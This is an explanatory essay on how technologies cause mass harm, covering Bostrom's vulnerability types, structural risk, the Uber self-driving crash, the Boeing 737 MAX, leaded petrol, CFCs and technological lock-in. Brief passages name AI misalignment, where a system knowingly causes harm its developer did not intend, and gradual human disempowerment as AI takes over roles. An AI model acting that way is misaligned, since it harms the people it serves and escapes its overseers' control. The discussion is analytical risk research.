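# How New Technologies Cause Major Harm: Adoption Without Deliberation, Malicious Use and Malfunction

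## Three ways a new technology can do great harm

Major technological harm is damage to large numbers of people resulting from the invention, spread or use of a technology. Such harm is the exception. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), judges the combined effect of human invention so far "overwhelmingly positive", and notes that incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. But nuclear weapons gave a few governments the means to kill hundreds of millions of people, and some researchers expect other inventions to be similarly dangerous. *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, lists synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial intelligence (AI) as sources of catastrophic risk, through new weapons of mass destruction, a new arms race or "accidental misuse".

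A new technology can cause harm on this scale in three ways. *Adoption without deliberation* is widespread use of a technology before the people affected, or bodies acting for them, have weighed its consequences and had the chance to choose differently. *Malicious use* is use by someone who intends the harm. *Malfunction* is harm from a technology behaving in a way that neither its makers nor its users intended.

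Cars can do harm in all three ways. A driver who steers into a crowd on purpose uses the car maliciously, and a car whose brakes fail on a hill malfunctions. Millions of people also adopted petrol cars without deliberation, before any parliament had considered how the exhaust would affect the climate. Together, those cars warm the planet even when they all work properly and are driven carefully.

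### What counts as deliberation

Whether a society has deliberated about a technology depends on who weighs the consequences, what information they have, and whether they have the power to refuse it. They must be the people who will bear the consequences, or a body that acts for them, such as a legislature, a regulator or a court. When a buyer compares two cars on price and comfort, the people who will live with the exhaust have no part in the decision. Experts do not automatically represent the public either. Bostrom remarks that the people who allocate science funding may have different priorities from the public that pays for it.

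Deliberation requires information because developers usually know more about a technology's faults than the people who have to approve it. A regulator who sees only what the manufacturer chooses to show may not be evaluating the technology that people will actually use. Deliberation also requires the power to refuse, so a public consultation does not qualify if the product will go on sale regardless of the public's views.

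Deciding whether to use a new technology is seldom easy. *The Great Downside Dilemma for Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes a choice between using a technology that might fail catastrophically and living with the problems it would have solved. A body with good information and full authority can still choose wrongly. The resulting harm then comes from a mistake of judgement, not from adoption without deliberation.

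### How much harm is great harm

Two thresholds of severity recur in the literature. The lower one, which Bostrom calls *civilizational devastation*, is an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. In today's population of about eight billion, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. No event in modern history has come close to this threshold. By Bostrom's comparison, the two World Wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, while the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy mostly recovered within a few years.

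The higher threshold is *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some researchers fear that such a loss could come through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence as AI takes over the roles that made them necessary. Bostrom uses the lower threshold because he is asking how bad the danger would have to be before reasonable people accepted drastic remedies such as pervasive surveillance or a world government. Someone who values national sovereignty might give it up to prevent a nuclear holocaust, even one that humanity would survive.

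The next two examples are modern disasters, the first of which killed one person and the second 346. Both fall far below the two thresholds, but investigators reconstructed their causes in detail, so they are useful for testing definitions.

### Looking past the last step

Writers on AI risk mostly divided it into accidents and misuse when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division misses a great deal. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents meant harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then concentrate on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment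 for culprits. The chain is often much longer, so there are more points at which someone could have intervened.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to start the war and to widen it. The mobilization timetables interlocked, so a government that called up its army had to do it quickly and all at once. Leaders with largely defensive aims, unsure what their neighbours intended, therefore had little room to wait or to mobilize only in part. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example is stronger as an illustration of a possible mechanism than as an explanation of the war.

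The other example is a crash on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the brittle vision of self-driving cars. Preliminary findings reported by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED then showed that the car's sensors had detected the woman about six seconds before impact, probably early enough to brake. The emergency braking was off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers had disabled it because an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

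The full investigation, which ended nine months after their essay, complicates this story. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a real failure of perception. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle. With each new label it dropped the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path.

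Uber had also deactivated the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. It had programmed its own software to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If a collision had become unavoidable by the end of that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, and she was looking down towards her phone.

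The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. So Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the technical failure too little weight. Their main point still holds, because an inquiry into the operator alone would have missed the decisions that made her the main safeguard.

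Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a *structural perspective* in addition to the other two. People who think about misuse ask how to change a malicious person's motives or access, and people who think about accidents ask how to make an engineer more careful or competent. Both assume that changing one agent would greatly reduce the danger. The structural perspective starts from situations where changing one agent would not do so. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Technology and incentives also influence each other, as when railways changed the incentives of governments and market pressure changed how engineers set up a car.

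*Structural risk* is harm that arises because a technology changes incentives and circumstances, even though nobody misuses it and nothing breaks. It overlaps with adoption without deliberation, but it can also occur after careful deliberation. A government may study a weapon for years, conclude that the world would be safer without it, and build it anyway because a rival will. The structure of the situation leaves the government no real power to refuse.

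Researchers still disagree about whether structural risk is a distinct category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay that draws heavily on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, treats structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks into three kinds but also stresses how they contribute to accidents and misuse. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, treat structural risks as a separate area alongside misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend) and mistakes (the system causes harm without realizing it). They limit structural risks to harms that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or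 safety controls, would not have prevented. They separated the four areas according to the remedies each needs, and note that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

### Bostrom's four types of vulnerability

Bostrom divides the subject differently, asking what kinds of technology would devastate civilization by default, given the world as it is. He calls the world's present state the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

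| Type | Definition | Bostrom's illustration | Nearest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it make devastation extremely likely | "Easy nukes" | Malicious use |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | "Safe first strike" | None neatly |
| Type-2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming" | Adoption without deliberation, in part |
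| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that makes accidental devastation the default result of its discovery | "Surprising strangelets" (a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter) | Malfunction, in part |

Only Type-1 matches closely. Type-0 is narrower than malfunction because Bostrom limits it to bad luck, where the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, honestly believing that the benefits outweighed the harms. This excludes a disaster caused by cutting corners to beat a competitor. Type-2b resembles the case of the petrol car, but information alone does not solve that problem. Drivers who understand climate change still have reasons to drive, and one driver who gives up driving changes almost nothing, so deliberation helps only if some institution can decide for all drivers at once.

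Type-2a does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. Suppose that whichever of two nuclear powers struck first would survive and the other would perish. A president who orders the strike intends the destruction, so it technically counts as malicious use. But the motive is fear, and Bostrom argues that such incentives would move a wide range of normal people in the same position. Keeping weapons away from villains, the obvious remedy for malicious use, would not prevent this. The weapon has not malfunctioned, and the president's advisers may have deliberated for decades.

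Type-2a also includes gambles in which nobody wants the harm. Bostrom imagines a leading AI developer that must either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to a more reckless rival. His nuclear version, "Castle Bravissimo", is named after Castle Bravo, a 1954 bomb test whose yield scientists badly underestimated. In it, the Manhattan Project's scientists calculate a 1 per cent chance that the first atomic explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and know that settling the question would take another ten years. They would much rather wait, but they fear a German bomb. If they test and the atmosphere burns, civilization ends in an accident that they risked because of a race. Bostrom concedes that the case fits Type-0 only ambiguously and also fits Type-2a, so his types overlap much as the three routes do.

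### Blame and the word "accident"

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to both terms in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, without accounting for the harm to others, which he considers the default for any technology with large side effects and no regulation. He argued that calling the resulting disaster an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He also objected to "misuse" because it suggests a supervillain. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

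Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" does suggest blame when it describes the failure of a product on the market. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. He agreed that "accident" conveys a lack of blame outside the deployment of a product. Krueger called this a good point and partly conceded the argument about rhetoric. But he still thought "structural" was often the better description. He worried that without it people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them towards less caution.

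Published definitions of "accident" support both men. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Krueger names as having used the distinction, defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" of machine learning systems, a definition that excuses no one. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines them as harm that occurs although developers have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices, which includes the exoneration Krueger was complaining about.

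"Malfunction" avoids some of the trouble because it describes what the device did and leaves open who was at fault. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows an older scale of fault from law: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident (a chance the person couldn't have been expected to know about). A malfunction can fall into several of these categories.

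Krueger later added that he was mainly objecting to the assumption that every disaster must be either an accident or misuse. Even his critics agreed with him on this. Steven Byrnes, who saw nothing odd in blaming people for accidents, gave an example that he would call neither: two countries fight a war with advanced AI on both sides, each system does what its generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire.

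### The Boeing 737 MAX

Shah's example, the Boeing 737 MAX, is useful because it involved a defect, a regulator and a competitor. The aircraft's flight computer contained the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS acted on the reading of only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, reconstructs what followed.

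On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS began to force the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the horizontal stabilizer, the movable surface on the tail that MCAS was driving. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but did not record that cutting the power had saved the flight. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times as they tried to keep the nose up, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

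This was a malfunction, because neither Boeing nor the pilots intended the software to dive a sound aircraft into the ground. It was also a failure of deliberation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which acts on passengers' behalf, could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but approved it in March 2017. The agency was poorly informed and not independent enough. A fact sheet from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) records that Boeing changed MCAS during development so that it no longer activated only in steep turns at high speed. The committee's investigators found that the FAA's oversight of MCAS was fragmented and that nobody had told pilots about the system. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and the company's influence over its own oversight among the committee's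 five main factors.

Another of the five is production pressure. Boeing cut costs and held to its timetable to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the same kind of structural cause at Uber. The crashes are still not a structural risk in the strict sense of Shah and colleagues, since changing a single system, such as making MCAS compare both sensors, could well have prevented them. But competitive pressure is part of the explanation, which is a reason to prefer the looser reading, which treats structure as a perspective.

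Malicious use is the only route that seems absent, but Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reports that investigators identified deception by the company as one of the causes. Someone can deliberately deceive a regulator without wanting an aircraft to crash. On the lawyers' scale, such conduct looks like recklessness or negligence, and it would be wrong to call it an "accident" in Krueger's exculpatory sense.

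Complying with regulations does not guarantee safety. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with regulations. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee answered that two deadly crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months showed the regulatory system to be "fundamentally flawed". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three earlier technological disasters to argue more generally that organizations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. The 737 MAX case supports the claim about completed processes, but it offers weaker support for the claim that negligence need not be involved.

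*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that safety engineers distinguish accidents, which are outcomes, from hazards, which are conditions in a system that can lead to an accident but have not yet done so. The single-sensor design was a hazard from the day the aircraft entered service, and so were a poorly informed regulator and crews who did not know that MCAS existed. It took several of these hazards together to cause the crashes. The three routes are causes of this kind, so they can combine in one event, and fixing one may leave the others in place. Better software would have fixed the malfunction in MCAS, but the FAA would have remained as dependent on Boeing as before.

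## How technologies spread before anyone has decided on them

The FAA reviewed the 737 MAX, though poorly, before it carried passengers, but most new technologies never go before a body that can reject them. People and companies adopt them one purchase at a time, and public institutions mostly respond after harm has appeared. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews attributes this delay in the United States to the way courts and legislatures ordinarily work. Someone who sues over an injury usually needs evidence that it has happened, and legislators normally take up a problem only after it has attracted headlines and organized campaigners.

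Markets reject many bad ideas, but buyers judge an innovation by what it does for them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes a typical pattern in which an innovation's benefits are concrete, immediate and private, while its harms are diffuse, delayed and collective.

### Small harms that add up

Invented numbers can show the incentives behind Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability, which resembles the case of the petrol car. Suppose a million people can each buy a machine that gives its owner £100 of benefit and causes £300 of harm, spread evenly across the million people. The owner's share of that harm is 0.03 pence. If everyone buys, each person gains £100, suffers £300 of harm and ends up £200 worse off than if nobody had bought. Someone who works this out in advance still does better by buying, because abstaining costs her £100 and spares her 0.03 pence.

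Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. He adds that cheaper fossil fuels would make matters worse, as would a long period in which the gases build up with little visible effect before temperatures shoot up. He does not claim that real global warming reaches his threshold of devastation. But industrial countries had built their economies on coal before anyone estimated how strongly the climate would respond, so the milder outcome was not the result of their foresight.

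Bostrom notes that global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who can drive did so. Money, status and convenience lead many people to drive, so a remedy has to change those incentives, for instance through a tax, a ban or a cleaner substitute.

### The price of holding back

A person who refuses the machine in the example loses £100, but a state or company that refuses a powerful technology may lose a war or go bankrupt. Allan Dafoe, co-author of the essay on structural risk, based a theory on this in 2015. Critics use the label *technological determinism* to dismiss claims that technology develops somewhat independently of human wishes and shapes society. Dafoe thought these claims deserved to be taken more seriously, and proposed a mechanism for them that he called "military–economic adaptationism".

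New technologies spread through a form of selection. A new technology makes its adopters richer or stronger, and rivals who refuse it lose markets, territory or independence. Others see this and copy the winners. Eventually most of the surviving societies use the technology, including some that would have preferred a world without it. People choose at every step, but competition has removed most of the alternatives. The losers may have had no say at all. Bostrom notes that European inventions in ocean travel and warfare devastated the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

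The pressure to adopt a technology can vary with the threat from rivals, as it did in Japan. Its rulers restricted firearms for more than two centuries, while the country was largely closed to foreigners and no stronger rival challenged it. Historians dispute how far guns disappeared. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rebuilt its army and navy on Western lines within a few decades.

The theory covers only technologies that bring wealth or power, and it is easy to overuse because whatever survived looks inevitable in hindsight. Dafoe accepted that his opponents, who stress how inventors, regulators and users shape technology, may be right at a different scale. A city can ban cars from its centre with little risk of being conquered, but the risk would be much larger for a great power that gave up motor vehicles altogether. Some researchers expect similar pressure on companies and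 governments to hand decisions to AI.

### When one actor can decide for everyone

A technology can also spread because a single actor releases it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is about groups in which every member wants the common good and any one member can take a step on behalf of all. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some error. If they all act on their own estimates, the group takes the step whenever its most optimistic member thinks it is worthwhile. The group therefore takes harmful steps too often, even when its members are unbiased on average, a problem called the *unilateralist's curse*.

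Suppose ten groups could each release a new organism to control a pest, and the release would in fact do more harm than good. Each group has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as beneficial, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten correctly hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is therefore about 65 per cent. In general, for N groups that each have a probability p of making this error:

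P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each group has a 10 per cent chance of erring, the chance that at least one errs is 41 per cent with five groups and 88 per cent with twenty. These figures assume that the groups err independently. If the groups relied on the same data and always erred together, the chance would be 10 per cent. Real groups probably fall between these extremes, because researchers read the same journals but do not reach the same conclusions.

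Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits sent to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits there. Austin expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. He wanted something to hunt, so he does not quite fit the model of an actor concerned only with the common good. A better fit would be a government that cooled the climate on its own because it sincerely thought everyone would benefit.

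Voting largely removes the problem. If the ten groups accepted a majority decision, six of them would have to make the same error, which would happen about once in 7,000 cases. Groups that cannot confer can each demand a larger estimated benefit before acting, and each should be more cautious when there are more groups. But giving every member a veto creates the opposite bias, because the most pessimistic member can block a beneficial step. Bostrom and colleagues cite the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, any one of which can stop a resolution.

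Bostrom and colleagues also raise a serious objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed a leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, discusses this objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They add that earlier societies suppressed independent thought so heavily that a bias towards action may have been a useful correction, whereas modern science rewards people for being first.

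Neither side has counted the good and bad unilateral acts, so the historical question is unsettled. The formula holds either way, because it covers only steps that are in fact harmful. The objection applies to the advice to conform, which would also prevent some good steps. Losing those is easier to justify when the step is releasing a self-spreading organism than when it is leaking a document.

### Lock-in

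Once a technology has gained a lead, it can keep spreading among people who would have preferred something else. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this with two technologies, each of which becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Economists call this *increasing returns to adoption*. It can come from engineers learning from machines in use, or from compatibility, as when a typist benefits from learning the keyboard that most offices own.

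In the model, R-adopters naturally prefer technology A and S-adopters naturally prefer technology B. Adopters arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be either kind, and permanently choose whichever technology offers them the higher payoff at that moment.

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R (prefers A) | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S (prefers B) | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

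Here a and b are the technologies' own merits in the eyes of each kind of adopter, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each. The values r and s measure how much every earlier adopter adds to the payoff. An S-adopter gives up B and takes A when

a_S + s × n_A > b_S + s × n_B

Collecting the numbers of adopters on one side gives

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

So an S-adopter switches to A when A's lead exceeds the strength of their preference for B divided by the value to them of one extra adopter. Likewise, an R-adopter switches to B when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R) / r.

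Suppose S-adopters prefer B on its merits by 10 points, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 3 points to its value. A lead of three adopters would give A only 9 extra points, so A needs a lead of four for S-adopters to choose it. From then on both kinds of adopter choose A, and every choice widens the gap. Until one technology gets far enough ahead, the lead moves up and down like a running score of coin tosses, but it eventually reaches one of the two limits. If R-adopters prefer A by 10 points, each technology has an even chance of winning, and the contest lasts 16 adoptions on average. If they prefer A by only 5 points, B needs a lead of just two, and A's chance of winning falls to one in three.

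The order in which a few early customers happen to arrive can therefore decide the result. A small subsidy might change the outcome while the contest is close, but not once the gap in payoffs is larger than the subsidy. But two rival technologies can share the market indefinitely if their advantages from wider adoption level off, or if they become more expensive with use, as dams do when the best sites run out.

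Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, applied the idea to cars. Steam, electric and petrol engines competed in the 1890s, and petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Arthur thought steam might have proved preferable with equal development, though this is hard to test. In 1990, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticised his other well-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, arguing that the evidence for a faster rival layout was weak.

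Lock-in can cause great harm even if such critics are right about inferior products. The adopters in Arthur's model consider only their own payoffs, so damage to other people doesn't affect which technology wins. A technology can be the best available for its users, harm everyone else, and be very hard to replace.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma* in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could change it easily but is unlikely to, because it does not know what effects the technology will have. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses, habits and political careers around it, and this lock-in makes changing it slow and expensive. The case for waiting until more is known starts from this dilemma, though waiting has its own drawbacks.

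Political pressure can make the ignorance worse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares Collingridge's account with work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on natural resources such as fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take, and people who profit from fishing press governments to settle the doubt in favour of a larger catch. Overfishing follows despite laws meant to prevent it.

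*Social Control of Technological Risks* also argues that the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. Rich democracies have reduced many kinds of pollution and industrial danger since Collingridge wrote. One reason is that new machines often do harm in familiar ways. Chemists know what happens to the gases a new engine emits, even though engineers may not know how the engine will change society. Regulation still tends to arrive late, for example after millions of dirty cars are on the road, and the delay is tolerable only if the environment does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime. The dilemma remains severe for harms whose mechanism nobody has identified yet, and for harms that depend on how people and governments respond to the technology.

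### Sleepwalking

Collingridge asked whether societies can control technology, while the political theorist Langdon Winner asked why they so seldom try. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner described "technological somnambulism", a tendency to sleepwalk through the changes that technology makes to human life. He argued that people think of a technology as a tool they can pick up and put down. They leave its design to engineers and ask whether it works, but few ask how it will change work, travel or friendship once everyone has it.

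Dotson (2015) extended this line of thought to "permissionless innovation", the Silicon Valley doctrine that inventors should not need prior approval. Dotson was interested in how citizens come to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable. This belief can be partly self-fulfilling, since people who think a technology is coming regardless have little reason to organize against it.

Yet many societies have consciously debated or resisted new technologies. Andrews points out that the Amish deliberate before they let members of their community adopt one. In the 1960s and 1970s, protesters in many rich countries fought urban motorways and nuclear power stations. Winner's metaphor of sleepwalking seems to suit convenient products that change life gradually better than it suits a nuclear reactor that neighbours can see. People who recognise a danger can still fail to stop it, as the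 opponents of leaded petrol did.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which allowed manufacturers to build more powerful engines. The fuel went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923, although physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and several American cities and states banned leaded petrol.

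The manufacturer suspended sales of leaded petrol in May 1925, when the US Surgeon General held a public conference on the fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before the public and the government noticed. A panel of experts examined about 250 men and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It cautioned that longer experience might reveal chronic harm, and asked for further publicly funded research. Sales resumed, and for the next four decades the lead and car industries paid for most of the research on the subject.

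This was a real attempt at deliberation, and it failed mainly for lack of information. A study of a few hundred grown men over several months could detect obvious poisoning, but not slow damage to children who breathed exhaust for years. Nobody with authority over the fuel then insisted on the longer studies. Meanwhile, car makers designed engines for leaded petrol and refiners built their business around it, much as one would expect from Arthur's model.

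The United States gave up leaded petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers began fitting widely in 1975 to clean up other exhaust gases. New cars therefore needed unleaded petrol. A full American ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale in Dayton.

In US health surveys, the average concentration of lead in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to 2.8 in 1988–91. Most of the lead in petrol was gone by then, but manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in most food cans. Michael McFarland, Mathew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points each, or 824 million points in total. That figure comes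 from a reconstruction of past exposure, so it is less certain than the blood measurements.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and a leak could kill a family. CFCs did not burn and were barely toxic. Manufacturers later put them into spray cans, foams and air conditioners, and by 1974 the world was producing about 800,000 tonnes of the two main types a year. James Lovelock, the British scientist who had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that their presence posed no conceivable hazard.

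In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified a danger from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before other reactions remove it. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

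Governments only partly acted on this warning. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but producers disputed the theory and other uses grew. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments turned this into a phase-out. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066.

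In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, assuming that CFC production would have grown by 3 per cent a year. In that simulation two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues added the damage this radiation would do to plants. In their simulation, weaker plant growth left more carbon dioxide in the air, which, together with the warming from the CFCs themselves, made the planet about 2.5 degrees Celsius hotter by the end of this century. Both scenarios assume that governments would have done nothing as the ozone disappeared, so they probably overstate what the protocol alone achieved.

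People can expect a consequence without intending it. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness and warns the patient not to drive. The harm from leaded petrol was also expected, at least in outline, because qualified people predicted slow poisoning before the fuel was in general use. Nobody could have given such a warning about CFCs during their first four decades, because the relevant chemistry was unknown. CFCs began as something like a mild case of Bostrom's Type-0, a hidden risk, and came closer to Type-2b after 1974.

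The 1925 inquiry into leaded petrol might have prevented most of the harm if it had been given independent research funding and the authority to keep the fuel off the market until the results came in. An equally strong inquiry into CFCs in 1930 would probably have approved them, with good reason, because the refrigerants they replaced were killing people. The damage from CFCs was limited because, after they came into use, scientists kept investigating where the gas went and governments were still able to withdraw it.

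## Malicious use and the number of people able to cause mass harm

Neither Midgley nor the companies that sold his inventions meant to hurt anyone. Some people do want to kill on a large scale, but very few have had the means. Bostrom noted in 2019 that nine states had nuclear weapons and that no other group was known to have ever had them. He uses the term "Type-1 vulnerability" for the danger that a future technology will give individuals and small groups comparable power.

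### "Easy nukes"

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs that use this reaction turned out to need a fuel that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

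In this alternative history, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, some of the dismissed researchers would work out the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. Once the method was public, governments could confiscate glass and batteries but would never find them all. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who "want to 'see what would happen'" to destroy many cities. Even in his optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance.

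The argument behind the story has four premises: a technology makes mass destruction easy, many people gain access to it, a small fraction of them would use it, and states cannot stop them all. Bostrom calls this small fraction the "apocalyptic residual".

The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years if the same team could make, in a year, a biological weapon that killed billions from a single release.

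Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) uses the term "recipes for ruin" for simple, immensely destructive procedures that governments could hardly control. His "Friendly World Hypothesis", roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view, is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable. Nielsen thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it.

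Nielsen argues that a recipe for ruin could exist even though none has arisen by chance. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have occurred by chance, he says, while someone who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones. Experts can also be badly wrong about what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was the American armed forces' chief of staff, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

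Nielsen doubts that anyone could test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all future technologies and the danger of each depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a city with a fire brigade. The "easy nukes" story is therefore a good argument that the four premises together would lead to disaster, but not evidence that they will all come true.

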